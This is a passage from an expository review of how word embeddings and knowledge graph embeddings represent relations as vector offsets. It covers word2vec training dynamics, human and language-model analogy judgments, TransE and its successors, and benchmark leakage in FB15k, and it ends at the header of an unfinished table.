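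Random noise has a similar effect. Adding independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry of $\log M$ creates spurious eigenvalues of up to about $2\sigma\sqrt{2^d}$, while the attributes' eigenvalues grow in proportion to $2^d$. With eight attributes and $\sigma=1$, which typically multiplies or divides a ratio by almost three, the spurious eigenvalues reach about 32, compared with 52 for a gender attribute of strength 0.2. Accuracy in the simulations stayed excellent at about this noise level when the embeddings had few dimensions, but breaks down at around $2^{d/2}/\sigma$ dimensions, or 16 in this example.

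Real languages do not have a word for every combination of attributes. To test whether this matters, Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the 4,096 words that twelve attributes allow, leaving about 2% of the matrix. They also added noise with $\sigma=0.1$. Analogies still worked very well with twelve or more dimensions, because the attributes remain nearly uncorrelated in a large random sample.

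Gaps and errors in real text are less random than this. For example, no word is both a capital city and a past tense. The rock band Queen raises *queen*'s ratios with *guitar*, *album* and *drummer* together, so these errors create a strong direction of their own instead of averaging out.

### Comparison with Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues built embeddings from Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words and tested them on the Google set. They replaced $\log M$ with $\log(M+0.01)$, because the logarithm is minus infinity for words that never occur together. As in the model, accuracy rose with the number of dimensions, and the logarithm gave higher accuracy than $M$, levelling off at high dimensions. Setting the PMI of a relation's own pairs to zero reduced accuracy very little.

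The eigenvalues from Wikipedia also span a wide range, as the model predicts when strengths vary a lot. Korchinski and colleagues take this as evidence against Arora and colleagues' random-walk model, in which word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, because such vectors would give equal eigenvalues.

The agreement is in the shapes of curves and spectra. It supports the claim that a few strong directions, shared by many words, underlie analogies. It is weaker evidence for independent binary attributes, because the comparison can be made without identifying the attributes of actual words.

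### The order in which training learns directions

Word2vec adjusts its vectors in small steps and never computes an eigenvector. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out what such training learns after two simplifications. They gave each word a single vector, and they replaced word2vec's loss with an approximation for small dot products. If $x$ is the dot product of words $i$ and $j$, the pair contributes

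$$P(i,j)\Big(\frac{x^2}{4}-x\Big)+P(i)P(j)\Big(\frac{x^2}{4}+x\Big),$$

where the first part comes from real pairs and the second from random ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best dot product,

$$T_{ij}=\frac{2\,(M(i,j)-1)}{M(i,j)+1}.$$

$T$ is close to PMI for moderate ratios. If two words occur together twice as often as they would by chance, $T$ is 0.67 and the PMI is 0.69. But $T$ never falls below −2, whereas PMI falls without limit as the ratio approaches zero.

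Karkada and colleagues also weighted the pairs so that each counts equally, which has much the same purpose as word2vec's discarding of common words. Training then minimises the sum of $(v_i\cdot v_j-T_{ij})^2$ over all pairs, and the solution is given by the top $K$ eigenvectors of $T$. Levy and Goldberg had shown which matrix word2vec would factorise if it had enough dimensions, but not which approximation it learns when it has fewer. In this simplified version, the eigenvectors give that approximation exactly.

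The simplifications reduce accuracy only slightly. With 200 dimensions and two billion words of Wikipedia, the simplified model got 65.1% of the analogies right, compared with 68.0% for word2vec. A least-squares factorisation of plain PMI got only 8.4%, because it uses most of its capacity to fit the very negative values of word pairs that rarely occur together. So the logarithm helps only if something limits those values, such as the 0.01 that Korchinski and colleagues add or the formula for $T$ here.

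Training starts with very small vectors, and each eigenvector's direction then grows separately. If $u_k$ is the squared size of direction $k$ across all the words and $\lambda_k$ its eigenvalue, then

$$u_k(t)=\frac{u_k(0)\,e^{\lambda_k t}}{1+\frac{u_k(0)}{\lambda_k}\big(e^{\lambda_k t}-1\big)}.$$

The curve is S-shaped. It stays near zero, rises quickly, and levels off at $\lambda_k$, passing about half that height at time

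$$\tau_k=\frac{1}{\lambda_k}\log\frac{\lambda_k}{u_k(0)}.$$

Directions with large eigenvalues are therefore learned first. The word vectors at first lie almost along a line, then spread into a plane, and gain one dimension after another until they use all $K$. In the royalty and gender example, $T$ has eigenvalues of 2.61 for royalty and 0.71 for gender. If both directions start at 0.001, royalty is half learned at time 3.0 and gender at 9.2. For much of the time between, the vector for *king* is distinct from the one for *man* but hardly differs from the one for *queen*.

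The formula assumes that the vectors start aligned with the eigenvectors. Vectors that start at small random values quickly line up with them, before growing much, and experiments follow the predicted curves closely. Word2vec itself learns directions in a similar order, but less distinctly. When Karkada and colleagues introduced their two changes one at a time, the equal weighting produced the clean separation, and the approximate loss hardly affected it.

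### When analogies become solvable

On Wikipedia, the top directions represent broad topics, so the finer distinctions that analogies need must come from combining many directions. *Solvable Dynamics of Self-Supervised Word Embeddings and the Emergence of Analogical Reasoning*, an early version of the work by Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), reports that accuracy on each type of analogy is zero in small models and rises abruptly at a critical number of dimensions. This number differs between types of analogy, such as gender and nationality, and an estimate derived in the paper worked well in simulations.

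The final version treats the offsets of a relation as a shared vector plus noise. In every semantic category of the Google set, the strongest direction among the offsets was almost the same as that of their average. Karkada and colleagues subtracted the average and found that what remained resembled a matrix of random numbers. This fits Mikolov and colleagues' finding that averaging ten offsets improves accuracy.

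Adding dimensions improves the parallelogram only up to a point. As Karkada and colleagues increased the number of dimensions, the shared vector became weaker relative to the noise, and the cosine between the target point and the right answer fell dramatically. Accuracy often stayed high because all the other words also moved apart. The right answer's cosine with the target point remained roughly stable relative to its highest cosine with an unrelated word. Accuracy can therefore level off while the geometry gets worse, so a high score in a large embedding is compatible with the poorly aligned offsets that Fournier and colleagues measured.

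### Attributes with more values, and words with more senses

Many words have no gender, so Korchinski and colleagues also tried a third attribute value, 0, for neutral words. The direction that contrasts −1 with +1 remains, and a new direction separates neutral words from the rest. Attributes with many values can also preserve the parallelogram. If one attribute distinguishes countries from capitals and another has a value for each nation, $\log M$ is still a sum over attributes, and changing *country* to *capital* adds the same vector for every nation.

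The order and spacing of the values can matter more than their number. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied attributes that vary continuously, such as the time of year. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. They prove that this pattern of co-occurrence produces embeddings made of sine and cosine waves, whose largest components place the months on a circle.

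The relation "the following month" is then a rotation by 30 degrees, just as Paccanaro and Hinton's modular addition is a rotation. The statistics of text can therefore make a relation linear without making it an offset.

The circle of months is as robust as the parallelogram. When Karkada and colleagues set all co-occurrences between months to the chance level, the embeddings still put the months in the right order around a circle. The information comes from other seasonal words, such as *ski* and *beach*, and ten well-chosen ones were enough. The circle also formed in a model that Karkada and colleagues built with both binary attributes and a season.

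They had to leave *May* out when computing the circle's plane in the word embeddings, because its other meaning, as in "may I", shifts its vector. Neither model represents words with more than one meaning, and Korchinski and colleagues give *bank* as another example. A transformer can use context to choose the right sense. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, the months' arrangement became more circular from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that *May* was a month.

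The model does not explain attributes that form a hierarchy, such as *animal*, *mammal* and *dog*, which were already a problem for Rumelhart and Abrahamson. It also covers only relations that change one attribute and keep the rest. Going from *Chicago* to *Illinois* instead discards whatever distinguishes Chicago from other cities in the state, and it is hard to name any attribute that turns *fox* into *den*.

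## Whether analogies made by people and language models form parallelograms

Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed the parallelogram as a theory of how people reason, but tested it only with multiple-choice questions about mammals. Word embeddings assign a point to nearly every English word, so psychologists can now test the theory on many kinds of relation and let people answer freely. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) compared embeddings with people's judgments of whether two word pairs share a relation. *Parallelograms revisited* (Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, 2020) added a study of how people complete analogies.

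These tests use embeddings learned from text as a proxy for a person's mental space, which nobody can observe directly. The embeddings could therefore produce a poor fit even if the theory is correct.

### Completing analogies

Peterson and colleagues asked 486 people to fill in the last word of analogies such as answer : riddle :: key : ? and wrench : toolbox :: goldfish : ?. Each of the 858 problems got about 30 answers. On average, only about half of the people who answered a problem gave its most common answer.

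For each problem, Peterson and colleagues ranked every word in the vocabulary by three rules and checked how high people's answers came:

- The parallelogram rule ranks words by their cosine with $a^*-a+b$.
- The similarity rule ranks them by their cosine with $b$ alone, like Linzen's Only-b baseline.
- The nearest-neighbour rule, which Sadler and Shoben proposed in 1993, looks near $b$ if $a$ is closer to $a^*$ than to $b$, and near $a^*$ otherwise.

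The similarity rule did best. When it and the parallelogram rule ranked an answer differently, the similarity rule gave the better rank 53.9% of the time with word2vec vectors and 56.8% of the time with GloVe. The nearest-neighbour rule came between the other two with GloVe and did no better than the parallelogram rule with word2vec. For the most common answer to each problem, the parallelogram rule had a slightly better median rank than the similarity rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

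These margins are narrow, perhaps because the two rules overlap. Similarity to $b$ is one of the three terms in Levy and Goldberg's expansion of the parallelogram rule, so the comparison tests whether the other two help predict what people write. Overall, adding these terms made the predictions slightly worse.

People may still have considered the relation, since *bowl* would be a sensible answer to the goldfish problem as well as a word we would expect to find near *goldfish*. Peterson and colleagues add that people who feel rushed or confused may rely on similarity because it is easier to judge than a relation.

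### Judging relations directly

In the 2017 experiments, Chen and colleagues showed people two word pairs, such as kitten : cat and chick : chicken, and asked them to rate how similar the two relations were on a scale from 1 to 7. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 665 participants and about eleven ratings for each of 6,200 comparisons. Ratings averaged 5.01 when both pairs came from the same narrow relation and 2.70 when they came from different types of relation.

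If a relation is an offset, two pairs should seem more alike the more closely their offsets match. Chen and colleagues measured the match by the cosine between the offsets and by the distance between them. The distance takes the offsets' lengths into account and is closer to the 1973 theory.

Both measures predicted the ratings better for some types of relation than for others. The cosine did best on relations between an agent and an instrument, such as farmer : tractor. It failed completely for similar words (car : auto), opposites (old : young) and things paired with a quality they lack (fire : cold). Distance did better than the cosine on opposites and lacked qualities, and did very well on relations of place and time, such as library : book. Peterson and colleagues found that the pattern was not explained by people agreeing less about some relations.

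They suggest that for similar words, the length of the offset matters but not its direction. More generally, they propose that people may use different geometric rules for different relations, and would then have to learn which rule fits each relation.

People may instead represent relations separately from words, as a model called BART does. BART learned 79 relations from examples, and it uses the word2vec vectors of two words to calculate the probability that each relation holds between them. Snefjella, Ichien and colleagues, in *Predicting Human Judgments of Relational Similarity* (2022), tested it on the ratings that Peterson and colleagues had collected. BART's predictions correlated with these ratings at 0.46, compared with 0.34 for offsets between hidden states in the best layer of GPT-2 and below 0.22 for word2vec offsets.

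In *Predicting Patterns of Similarity Among Abstract Semantic Relations*, Ichien, Lu and Holyoak (2022) had 189 students arrange word pairs on a screen by the similarity of their relations. BART again predicted people's judgments better than word2vec offsets did. It had an advantage in both comparisons because its training examples came from the same collection as the pairs that people judged. But its only information about the words was their word2vec vectors, so, as with LRCos, the vectors contain more information about relations than a single subtraction recovers.

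### Order and context

The cosine and the distance between two offsets don't depend on their order. To test whether people's judgments are also symmetric, Chen and colleagues showed 500 comparisons between word pairs in both orders, with different people seeing each order. Participants saw one pair, thought about its relation, then saw the other pair and rated how similar the two relations were. Each comparison got about 50 ratings in each order.

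Reversing the order changed the rating significantly in 77 comparisons by the 2017 analysis and in 75 by the 2020 one, when chance would produce about 25. The largest change was for angry : smile and exhausted : run. The average rating was 4.76 with angry : smile first and 2.36 with exhausted : run first. Chen and colleagues suggest that people who start with *angry* think an angry person doesn't want to smile, and likewise an exhausted person doesn't want to run. People who start with *exhausted* may think that running causes exhaustion, which doesn't fit the other pair because smiling does not cause anger.

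The excess over chance is good evidence that some judgments are asymmetric, but it is much less clear which ones. Only three of the 75 differences remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for running 500 tests.

Distances must also obey the triangle inequality, so if $x$ is near $y$ and $y$ is near $z$, then $x$ cannot be very far from $z$. Chen and colleagues wrote twelve sets of three word pairs that they expected to break this rule. In one set, people rated nurse : patient :: mother : baby at 5.55 and mother : baby :: frog : tadpole at 6.35, but nurse : patient :: frog : tadpole at only 2.45. The first analogy works because a *mother* cares for her *baby*, and the second because she is its parent.

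To test the inequality, Peterson and colleagues rescaled each rating to a similarity $s$ between 0 and 1 and converted it to a distance $d$ by assuming $s=e^{-d}$, a law that the psychologist Roger Shepard had proposed. The two good analogies then have distances of 0.28 and 0.11, so the third distance should be at most their sum, 0.39, but it is 1.42. In nine of the twelve sets, the violation was larger than sampling error would explain.

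This result is weaker evidence against embeddings than the asymmetry is. The violation depends on the assumed law, since adding a large enough constant to every distance would remove it without changing their order. Cosines also allow two offsets to be very different from each other when both are moderately similar to a third. If each has a cosine of 0.3 with the third, they can be up to 145 degrees apart, which is a cosine of −0.82. Real offsets for the same relation seldom have cosines much higher than 0.3, so vectors could in principle produce the pattern in the ratings. The word2vec and GloVe vectors did not, because their cosines were not significantly lower for the analogies that people rated as bad.

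In 2017, Chen and colleagues wrote that better embedding methods could not overcome these violations. The 2020 paper limits the objection to models that give each word one fixed point, and therefore each pair of words one fixed offset. A model that adjusts vectors to context could represent *mother* and *baby* differently in the two analogies.

### The same problems given to language models

If the parallelogram predicts people's answers badly, it may be a poor theory of analogy, or people may often give poor analogies. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, tried to separate these explanations by giving 846 of the 2020 problems to six language models from 2025. They worded each problem four ways and ran each wording ten times per model, producing 203,040 answers to compare with 26,265 from people.

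They then asked 390 people to rate 4,048 completed analogies on a scale from 1 to 7, with eight to ten raters for each. The completions came from people and models, all for problems drawn from the SemEval relations. Five of the six models got higher average ratings than people did, by margins from 0.08 points (Gemma-3-27B) to 0.18 points (GPT-5-mini). The sixth, Qwen3-32B, was level with people.

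The models' advantage of under a fifth of a point is small and came mainly from people's less common answers. The most common answer made up 64% of people's responses to a problem and 85% of the models'. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model was significantly better than people, and Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B were slightly worse. But the models found some answers that people missed. Given enigma : puzzlement :: explosion : ?, they produced *shock*, which raters scored at 6.38, while the best human answer, *chaos*, got 5.62.

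### What the better-rated answers have in common

Liu and colleagues measured parallelogram alignment as the cosine between the offsets $a^*-a$ and $b^*-b$ in GloVe vectors. For each problem, they calculated how much the models' answers differed from people's in alignment, similarity to $b$, a nearest-neighbour score and word frequency. They tested which of these differences predicted the difference in ratings. The table gives standardised regression coefficients. A coefficient of 0.2 for alignment means that when the difference in alignment is one standard deviation larger, the difference in ratings tends to be 0.2 standard deviations larger. Some cells give a range because similarity to $b$ and the nearest-neighbour score overlap heavily, so Liu and colleagues put them in separate regressions.

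| Difference between models' and people's answers | All answers | Most common answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Parallelogram alignment | 0.21 to 0.23 | 0.19 to 0.23 |
| Similarity to $b$ | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| Nearest-neighbour score | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.09 |
| Word frequency | −0.19 | −0.17 to −0.16 |

The models' answers did better when they were more parallel to the example pair and when they used rarer words. Answers more similar to $b$ had slightly lower ratings. The effect of parallelism hardly changed when the comparison left out people's less common answers.

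This is better evidence than a high 3CosAdd score. Each comparison keeps $a$, $a^*$ and $b$ fixed and changes only the answer, so easy relations or close word pairs alone cannot produce the result. The support for the theory comes from the human raters, and the language models mainly supply alternative answers for them to rate.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the parallelogram describes how people evaluate analogies, even if it poorly describes how they produce them. The claim about evaluation holds on average, but the effect is modest. A standardised coefficient of 0.2 would account for about 4% of the variation in ratings if alignment were the only predictor. The result also does not address the earlier findings that offsets fail for whole classes of relation and that judgments change with the order of the pairs.

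Some of the new answers also depend on which relation a person or model uses. For diary : person :: biography : ?, people tended to answer *author*, the person who writes the biography, while the models tended to answer *subject*, the person it is about. Across such problems, raters did not consistently prefer either reading. The ratings also have biases. For sing : dirge :: cook : ?, raters preferred *meal* to *feast*, although Liu and colleagues argue that *feast* is the closer parallel because a dirge is a particular kind of song and a feast is a particular kind of meal.

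The evidence is mixed on whether people fall short when producing analogies. People gave more weak answers than the models did. But the similarity rule predicted the models' answers better than the parallelogram did, just as it had for people, even though models face no time pressure. Liu and colleagues explain this by saying that good answers tend to be similar to $b$, as *queen* has the right relation to *king* and is also similar to it. If so, the similarity rule's success in 2020 was not strong evidence that people neglect relations.

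Since all these alignments depend on GloVe, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned its vectors to satisfy the parallelogram constraint more closely. The tuned vectors' top-ranked words more often matched those that people and language models had given, and the vectors predicted human ratings better. This improvement suggests that parallelograms have something to do with good analogies. However, the tuning itself created some of these parallelograms, so finding them in the tuned vectors is not evidence that ordinary text produces them.

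### Parallelograms in the answers and in the model

A language model can choose words whose GloVe vectors form a parallelogram without subtracting any vectors. Liu and colleagues looked for the same structure inside the four models with public weights by calculating the alignment from hidden states at every fourth layer. When words were presented in isolation, the alignment's coefficient for predicting human ratings was 0.094 for Gemma-3-27B and between 0.033 and 0.041 for the other three, compared with 0.193 for GloVe. Hidden states from the complete analogy sentence predicted ratings even less well, although they include context that fixed word vectors lack.

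These low values do not rule out arithmetic on hidden states, because a few units with extreme values can dominate the cosine between raw hidden states and make it misleading. Snefjella and colleagues standardised every unit before comparing hidden states to avoid this problem. Human ratings also test what a model computes less directly than an intervention on its hidden states would.

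## TransE: relations trained to be offsets in knowledge graphs

*Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) introduced TransE, which trains its vectors so that each relation is an offset. Any parallelogram in word2vec's vectors is a by-product, because word2vec's training never compares one offset with another.

TransE learns from a knowledge graph instead of text. A knowledge graph is a database of facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). Freebase, a large graph of general knowledge, had about 1.2 billion such facts in 2013. WordNet, a dictionary database, links word senses by relations such as "has part".

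These graphs are incomplete, and filling the gaps is called link prediction. Given a subject and a relation, a model ranks every entity in the graph as a possible object, or it ranks possible subjects for a given relation and object. For example, if a graph contains Barack Obama's birthplace and the country it is in, a model might predict his nationality.

### One training step

Write $s$ and $o$ for the vectors of the subject and object, and $r$ for the offset of the relation. TransE rates a fact as more plausible the smaller the distance

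$$d(s+r,\,o)=\|s+r-o\|.$$

Bordes and colleagues chose offsets mainly because hierarchies are common in knowledge graphs. In a drawing of a family tree, for example, every move from child to parent is roughly the same upward step. They also cite the word2vec results, where offsets for relations such as "capital of" had appeared "coincidentally rather than willingly".

Minimising this distance for true facts is not enough, because the vectors could collapse, as in Paccanaro and Hinton's system. TransE therefore compares each true fact with a corrupted one, made by replacing its subject or its object with a random entity. Training reduces

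$$\big[\gamma+d(s+r,\,o)-d(s'+r,\,o')\big]_+,$$

where $s'$ and $o'$ belong to the corrupted fact, and $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. The loss reaches zero once the corrupted fact's distance exceeds the true one's by the margin $\gamma$. Before each step, the program rescales all entity vectors to length 1, since otherwise it could meet the margin simply by making them longer.

As an example, the fact (Paris, capital of, France) can be given invented vectors: (0.6, 0.8) for Paris, (0.2, −0.3) for "capital of" and (1, 0) for France. The corrupted fact replaces France with Japan, whose vector is (0, 1). The margin is 1, and distance is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, one of the two measures that Bordes and colleagues tried.

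1. Paris plus the offset is (0.8, 0.5).
2. Its distance is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 from France and 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 from Japan.
3. The loss is 1 + 0.7 − 1.3 = 0.4, so the vectors need to change.
4. With a step size of 0.01, Paris moves to (0.62, 0.78) and the offset to (0.22, −0.32). France moves to (0.99, 0.01) and Japan to (−0.01, 1.01).
5. The distances are now 0.6 and 1.4, and the loss has halved to 0.2.

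Paris and the offset affect both distances, so their coordinates change by 0.02, twice as much as those of the countries. Training repeats this update for hundreds of thousands of facts. Each entity takes part in many relations but has only one vector, so its final position is a compromise among them.

### Results in 2013

Bordes and colleagues tested TransE on WN18, a part of WordNet with 40,943 entities and 18 relations, and on FB15k, a part of Freebase with 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations. They also used a larger part of Freebase with a million entities. Their main measure was Hits@10, the percentage of cases in which the correct entity ranks in the top ten. For the two smaller sets, they removed all other known correct answers before ranking, so that ranking those answers highly would not lower a model's score.

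| Model | WN18 | FB15k | Freebase, 1 million entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE with all offsets zero | 38.2 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| RESCAL (one matrix per relation) | 52.8 | 44.1 | not tested |
| SE (two matrices per relation) | 80.5 | 39.8 | 17.5 |
| TransE | 89.2 | 47.1 | 34.0 |

The first row is a control much like Linzen's Only-b baseline, since a model with no offsets can only predict entities close to the given one. The offsets help more for some relations than for others. When each subject has one object and each object one subject, the control found the right object in 34.3% of cases and TransE in 43.7%. When many subjects share an object, the control found it in 1.9% of cases and TransE in 66.7%.

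SE, an earlier model by Bordes and other colleagues, applies one matrix to the subject and another to the object. With one extra dimension it can reproduce TransE exactly, but it performed worse, even on facts from its own training set. There it placed 35.5% in the top ten, compared with TransE's 42.7%. Bordes and colleagues concluded that the more flexible models were too hard to train. That difficulty was a limit of the training methods of the time, so the table does not show that relations are offsets.

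### Symmetric relations and multiple answers

Marriage is symmetric, so if the graph contains (Ann, married to, Ben), then (Ben, married to, Ann) is also true. As with the synonyms *sofa* and *couch*, one offset can fit both directions exactly only if it is zero, so Ann ($s$) and Ben ($o$) would have the same vector.

An approximate fit doesn't avoid the problem. The two errors, $s+r-o$ and $o+r-s$, add up to $2r$, so

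$$\|s+r-o\|+\|o+r-s\|\ge 2\|r\|.$$

At least one of the two distances is therefore no smaller than $\|r\|$, which is also the distance from $s+r$ to $s$. So in at least one direction, the person we start from scores at least as well as the spouse. Similarly, 3CosAdd tends to return $b$ when the input words are allowed as answers. The usual link-prediction test does not exclude the input entity.

If a subject has two objects, $o_1$ and $o_2$, the triangle inequality gives

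$$\|o_1-o_2\|\le\|s+r-o_1\|+\|s+r-o_2\|.$$

When a subject has the same relation to two objects, the better TransE fits both facts, the closer together the objects' vectors must be. For example, the actor Anthony LaPaglia performed in both *Lantana*, a crime drama, and *Happy Feet*, a cartoon about penguins. Fitting both facts brings the two films' vectors together, although their different genres should keep them apart. Subjects that share an object under the same relation also come together, because adding the same offset to both subjects doesn't change the difference between them.

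The original scores reflect this limit. When each subject had many objects, TransE ranked the right object in the top ten only 19.7% of the time. But the limit is less strict in practice than in the algebra, since ranking needs only approximate positions. Using newer training methods, Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *RotatE*, raised this figure to 67.1%.

There is also a limit on what the relation can contribute to the ranking. With entity vectors of length 1, expanding the squared distance shows that, for a given subject and relation, TransE ranks objects by

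$$s\cdot o+r\cdot o.$$

The first term measures how similar the object is to the subject, and the second measures how well the object suits the relation. No term depends on the subject, relation and object together, so a relation adds the same amount to an object's score for every subject. Bordes and colleagues acknowledge that TransE fails on data where this three-way dependence is crucial, and give a small data set of kinship relations as an example.

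### Composing relations by addition

To follow one relation and then another, TransE adds their offsets. The offset for "mother" plus the offset for "husband" should therefore equal the offset for "father", and a model that learns this can infer facts missing from the graph.

Many relations do not compose by addition. Addition ignores order, so offsets put Alberto's uncle and father at the same point in Paccanaro and Hinton's example. Offsets also fail for transitive relations. Montmartre is in Paris, Paris is in France, and Montmartre is also in France. If $r$ is the offset for "located in", then $r+r=r$, so $r$ must be zero and all three places are at the same point.

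A model can score well despite this. In the Countries test, it has to infer which of five world regions a country is in, for instance from the region of its neighbour. If $n$ is the offset for "neighbour of" and $r$ is the offset for "located in", the rule that neighbours share a region requires $n+r=r$, so $n$ is zero and neighbouring countries should have the same vector. That does no harm when the model only has to predict the region they share. On the hardest version, Sun and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve (the chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one) of 0.96 for TransE and 0.95 for their own model, RotatE.

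### Projections, rotations and matrices

Later models change the operation to express more kinds of relation. In the table, $M$ and $R$ are matrices specific to one relation.

| Model | What training aims for | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | $s+r\approx o$ | Directed relations, inverses and composition by addition, but not symmetry between distinct entities |
| TransH | $s_\perp+r\approx o_\perp$, after projecting both onto a hyperplane | Symmetry and multiple answers, if the entities differ only in the direction removed |
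| TransR | $Ms+r\approx Mo$ | The same, but $M$ can remove several directions |
| RotatE | $o$ is $s$ with each coordinate rotated | Symmetry, direction, inverses and composition in which order makes no difference |
| RESCAL | A high score $s^\top Ro$ | Symmetric and directed relations, and several high-scoring objects |
| DistMult | The same, with a diagonal $R$ | Symmetric scores only |
| ComplEx | DistMult with complex numbers | Symmetric and directed relations and inverses, but no rule for composition |
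| Affine transformation model | An existing model's score, after affine maps of the entities | A different vector for each entity in each relation |

TransH and TransR remove part of each entity's vector before adding the offset, and the part removed depends on the relation. Ann and Ben can then have different vectors whose remaining parts are equal only when the relation is marriage.

In RotatE, each coordinate is a complex number, which can be drawn as a point in a plane, and a relation rotates it by a fixed angle. A rotation by 180 degrees swaps the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so it can represent a symmetric relation without giving both entities the same vector. After training on WN18, Sun and colleagues found that the angles for "similar to" were all close to 0 or 180 degrees. The angles for the hypernym relation (to a more general term) and the hyponym relation (to a more specific term)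 added up to 0 or 360 degrees, as inverse relations require.

RotatE's rotations preserve distances, so subjects that a relation maps exactly to the same object must have the same vector, as in TransE. The order in which relations are applied also makes no difference, because the angles in each coordinate add up. RotatE therefore doesn't solve the problem of Alberto's uncle.

RESCAL, DistMult and ComplEx use bilinear scores, which multiply the subject's vector by a matrix and take the dot product with each object's vector. This is a linear map followed by the kind of scoring used in a language model's output layer. Several objects can score highly without their vectors being close together.

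DistMult gives a fact and its reverse the same score, so it cannot distinguish (Obama, nationality, USA) from (USA, nationality, Obama). This has little effect on its results on FB15k, because most relations there have subjects and objects of different types.

*Improving Knowledge Graph Embedding Using Affine Transformations of Entities* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) proposed the last model in the table. Each relation has its own affine maps, which change the entity vectors before an existing method scores them. *RSCF* (2025) still counts distance-based models, which include TransE, as one of the two main approaches to link prediction. But it says a single vector per entity is insufficient for relations with multiple subjects or objects, and describes relation-specific transformations like these as an effective remedy.

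### Leaked answers and unequal tuning

The scores on WN18 and FB15k exaggerate how well all these models infer new facts. Many relations in the two sets are near-duplicates or inverses of each other, and the facts were split at random into training and test sets, so the training set often includes a test fact in another form. In 2015, Toutanova and Chen showed in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* that the training set directly linked the two entities in 80.9% of FB15k's test facts and 94.0% of WN18's.

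They then built a simple model with no embeddings. It learns which relations tend to link the same pairs of entities, in either direction, and checks whether the candidate pair already has such a link. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank, scaled so that 100 is perfect. On FB15k, the simple model scored 77.9, compared with 55.5 for their version of DistMult and 32.0 for an earlier run of TransE.

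To remove this shortcut, Toutanova and Chen started with the 401 most frequent relations in FB15k and dropped those that nearly duplicated or reversed another. This left 237 relations, so the new dataset is called FB15k-237. They also removed test facts whose entities were directly linked in the training set. WN18RR is a similar revision of WN18.

The simple model's MRR fell to 6.3 on the new set. A different baseline, which uses only how often each entity occurs as the subject or object of a relation, scored 23.5. It doesn't use the subject when it predicts an object, so it would rank the same countries first for every person's nationality. The best embedding model in that comparison scored 26.6. Much of a link-prediction score can therefore come from ranking each relation's common answers highly. Similarly, much of the agreement between encyclopedic offsets in word2vec comes from classes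 of words and not from true pairs.

Differences in training also distorted comparisons between models, since new models were often introduced with new training methods. *You CAN Teach an Old Dog New Tricks!* (Ruffinelli, Broscheit and Gemulla, 2020) retrained five models, searching a large range of settings for each. The table compares each model's first published MRR with its MRR after retraining.

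| Model | FB15k-237, first | FB15k-237, retrained | WN18RR, first | WN18RR, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESCAL | 27.0 | 35.7 | 42.0 | 46.7 |
| TransE | 29.4 | 31.3 | 22.6 | 22.8 |
| DistMult | 24.1 | 34.3 | 43.0 | 45.2 |
| ComplEx | 24.7 | 34.8 | 44.0 | 47.5 |
| ConvE (a convolutional network) | 32.5 | 33.9 | 43.0 | 44.2 |

On FB15k-237, the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 8.4 points to 4.4. RESCAL, the oldest of the five, rose from third place to first, while TransE fell from second to last. RESCAL's rise supports the view that matrices had done badly in 2013 because they were hard to train.

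The comparison may slightly understate TransE. Ruffinelli and colleagues could train it with only two of the seven combinations of training method and loss that they tried for the other models. Sun and colleagues had raised TransE's score on FB15k-237 from 29.7 to 33.2, 0.6 points below RotatE, by giving more weight to the corrupted facts that the model currently scores as most plausible. This weighting made a larger difference than replacing offsets with rotations.

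TransE's large deficit in mean reciprocal rank on WN18RR is harder to remove by tuning, but its Hits@10 there was 52.0, within the other models' range of 50.4 to 54.7. Symmetric relations, which make up over a third of the test facts, probably explain much of this difference. For these relations, TransE may rank the input entity first and the right answer second, which halves the reciprocal rank but doesn't change Hits@10.

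### Which relations need an offset, a matrix or both

These comparisons show that some relations suit offsets better than others, but they don't give a way to predict which. Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2019), in *Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings*, derived a prediction from Allen and Hospedales's theory of analogies. They assumed that the features of words that determine co-occurrence in text also determine which entities are related, so word embeddings and knowledge graph embeddings should have a similar structure.

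Consider the list of a word's PMI values with every other word. For any relation, each value in the list can stay the same between subject and object, change in a regular way, or be irrelevant. This gives three types of relation:

- Type R (relatedness): the two words share some associations, as *milk* and *cheese* do with *dairy* and *breakfast*, and the rest are irrelevant. A matrix can keep the directions for the shared associations and remove the others. No offset is needed.
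- Type S (specialisation): the words share some associations, and one word has extra ones, as *king* has those of *royal* in addition to those of *man*. The extra associations require an offset, and the shared ones a matrix.
- Type C (context shift): the words share some associations, and each has others of its own, as with an aircraft and its cabin. This also requires both.

For types S and C, the theory gives the condition $Ps+r\approx Po$, where $P$ is a projection matrix. TransR has this form. An offset alone is enough only in special cases, such as when the subject and object differ by exactly the same context in every pair.

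To test this, Allen and colleagues compared models on ten relations from WN18RR and twelve from NELL-995, another knowledge graph. They assigned each relation to a type by describing what its subjects and objects share and what is specific to each, without measuring word counts. Their main model, MuRE, multiplies the subject's vector by a diagonal matrix and adds an offset, which is a restricted affine map. It also gives each entity a bias, a number that raises or lowers that entity's score in every relation. The table gives Hits@10 for some of the relations and for each whole data set. Its "offset and biases" column is for MuRE without the matrix.

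| Relation | Type | TransE | Offset and biases | DistMult (matrix only) | MuRE (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
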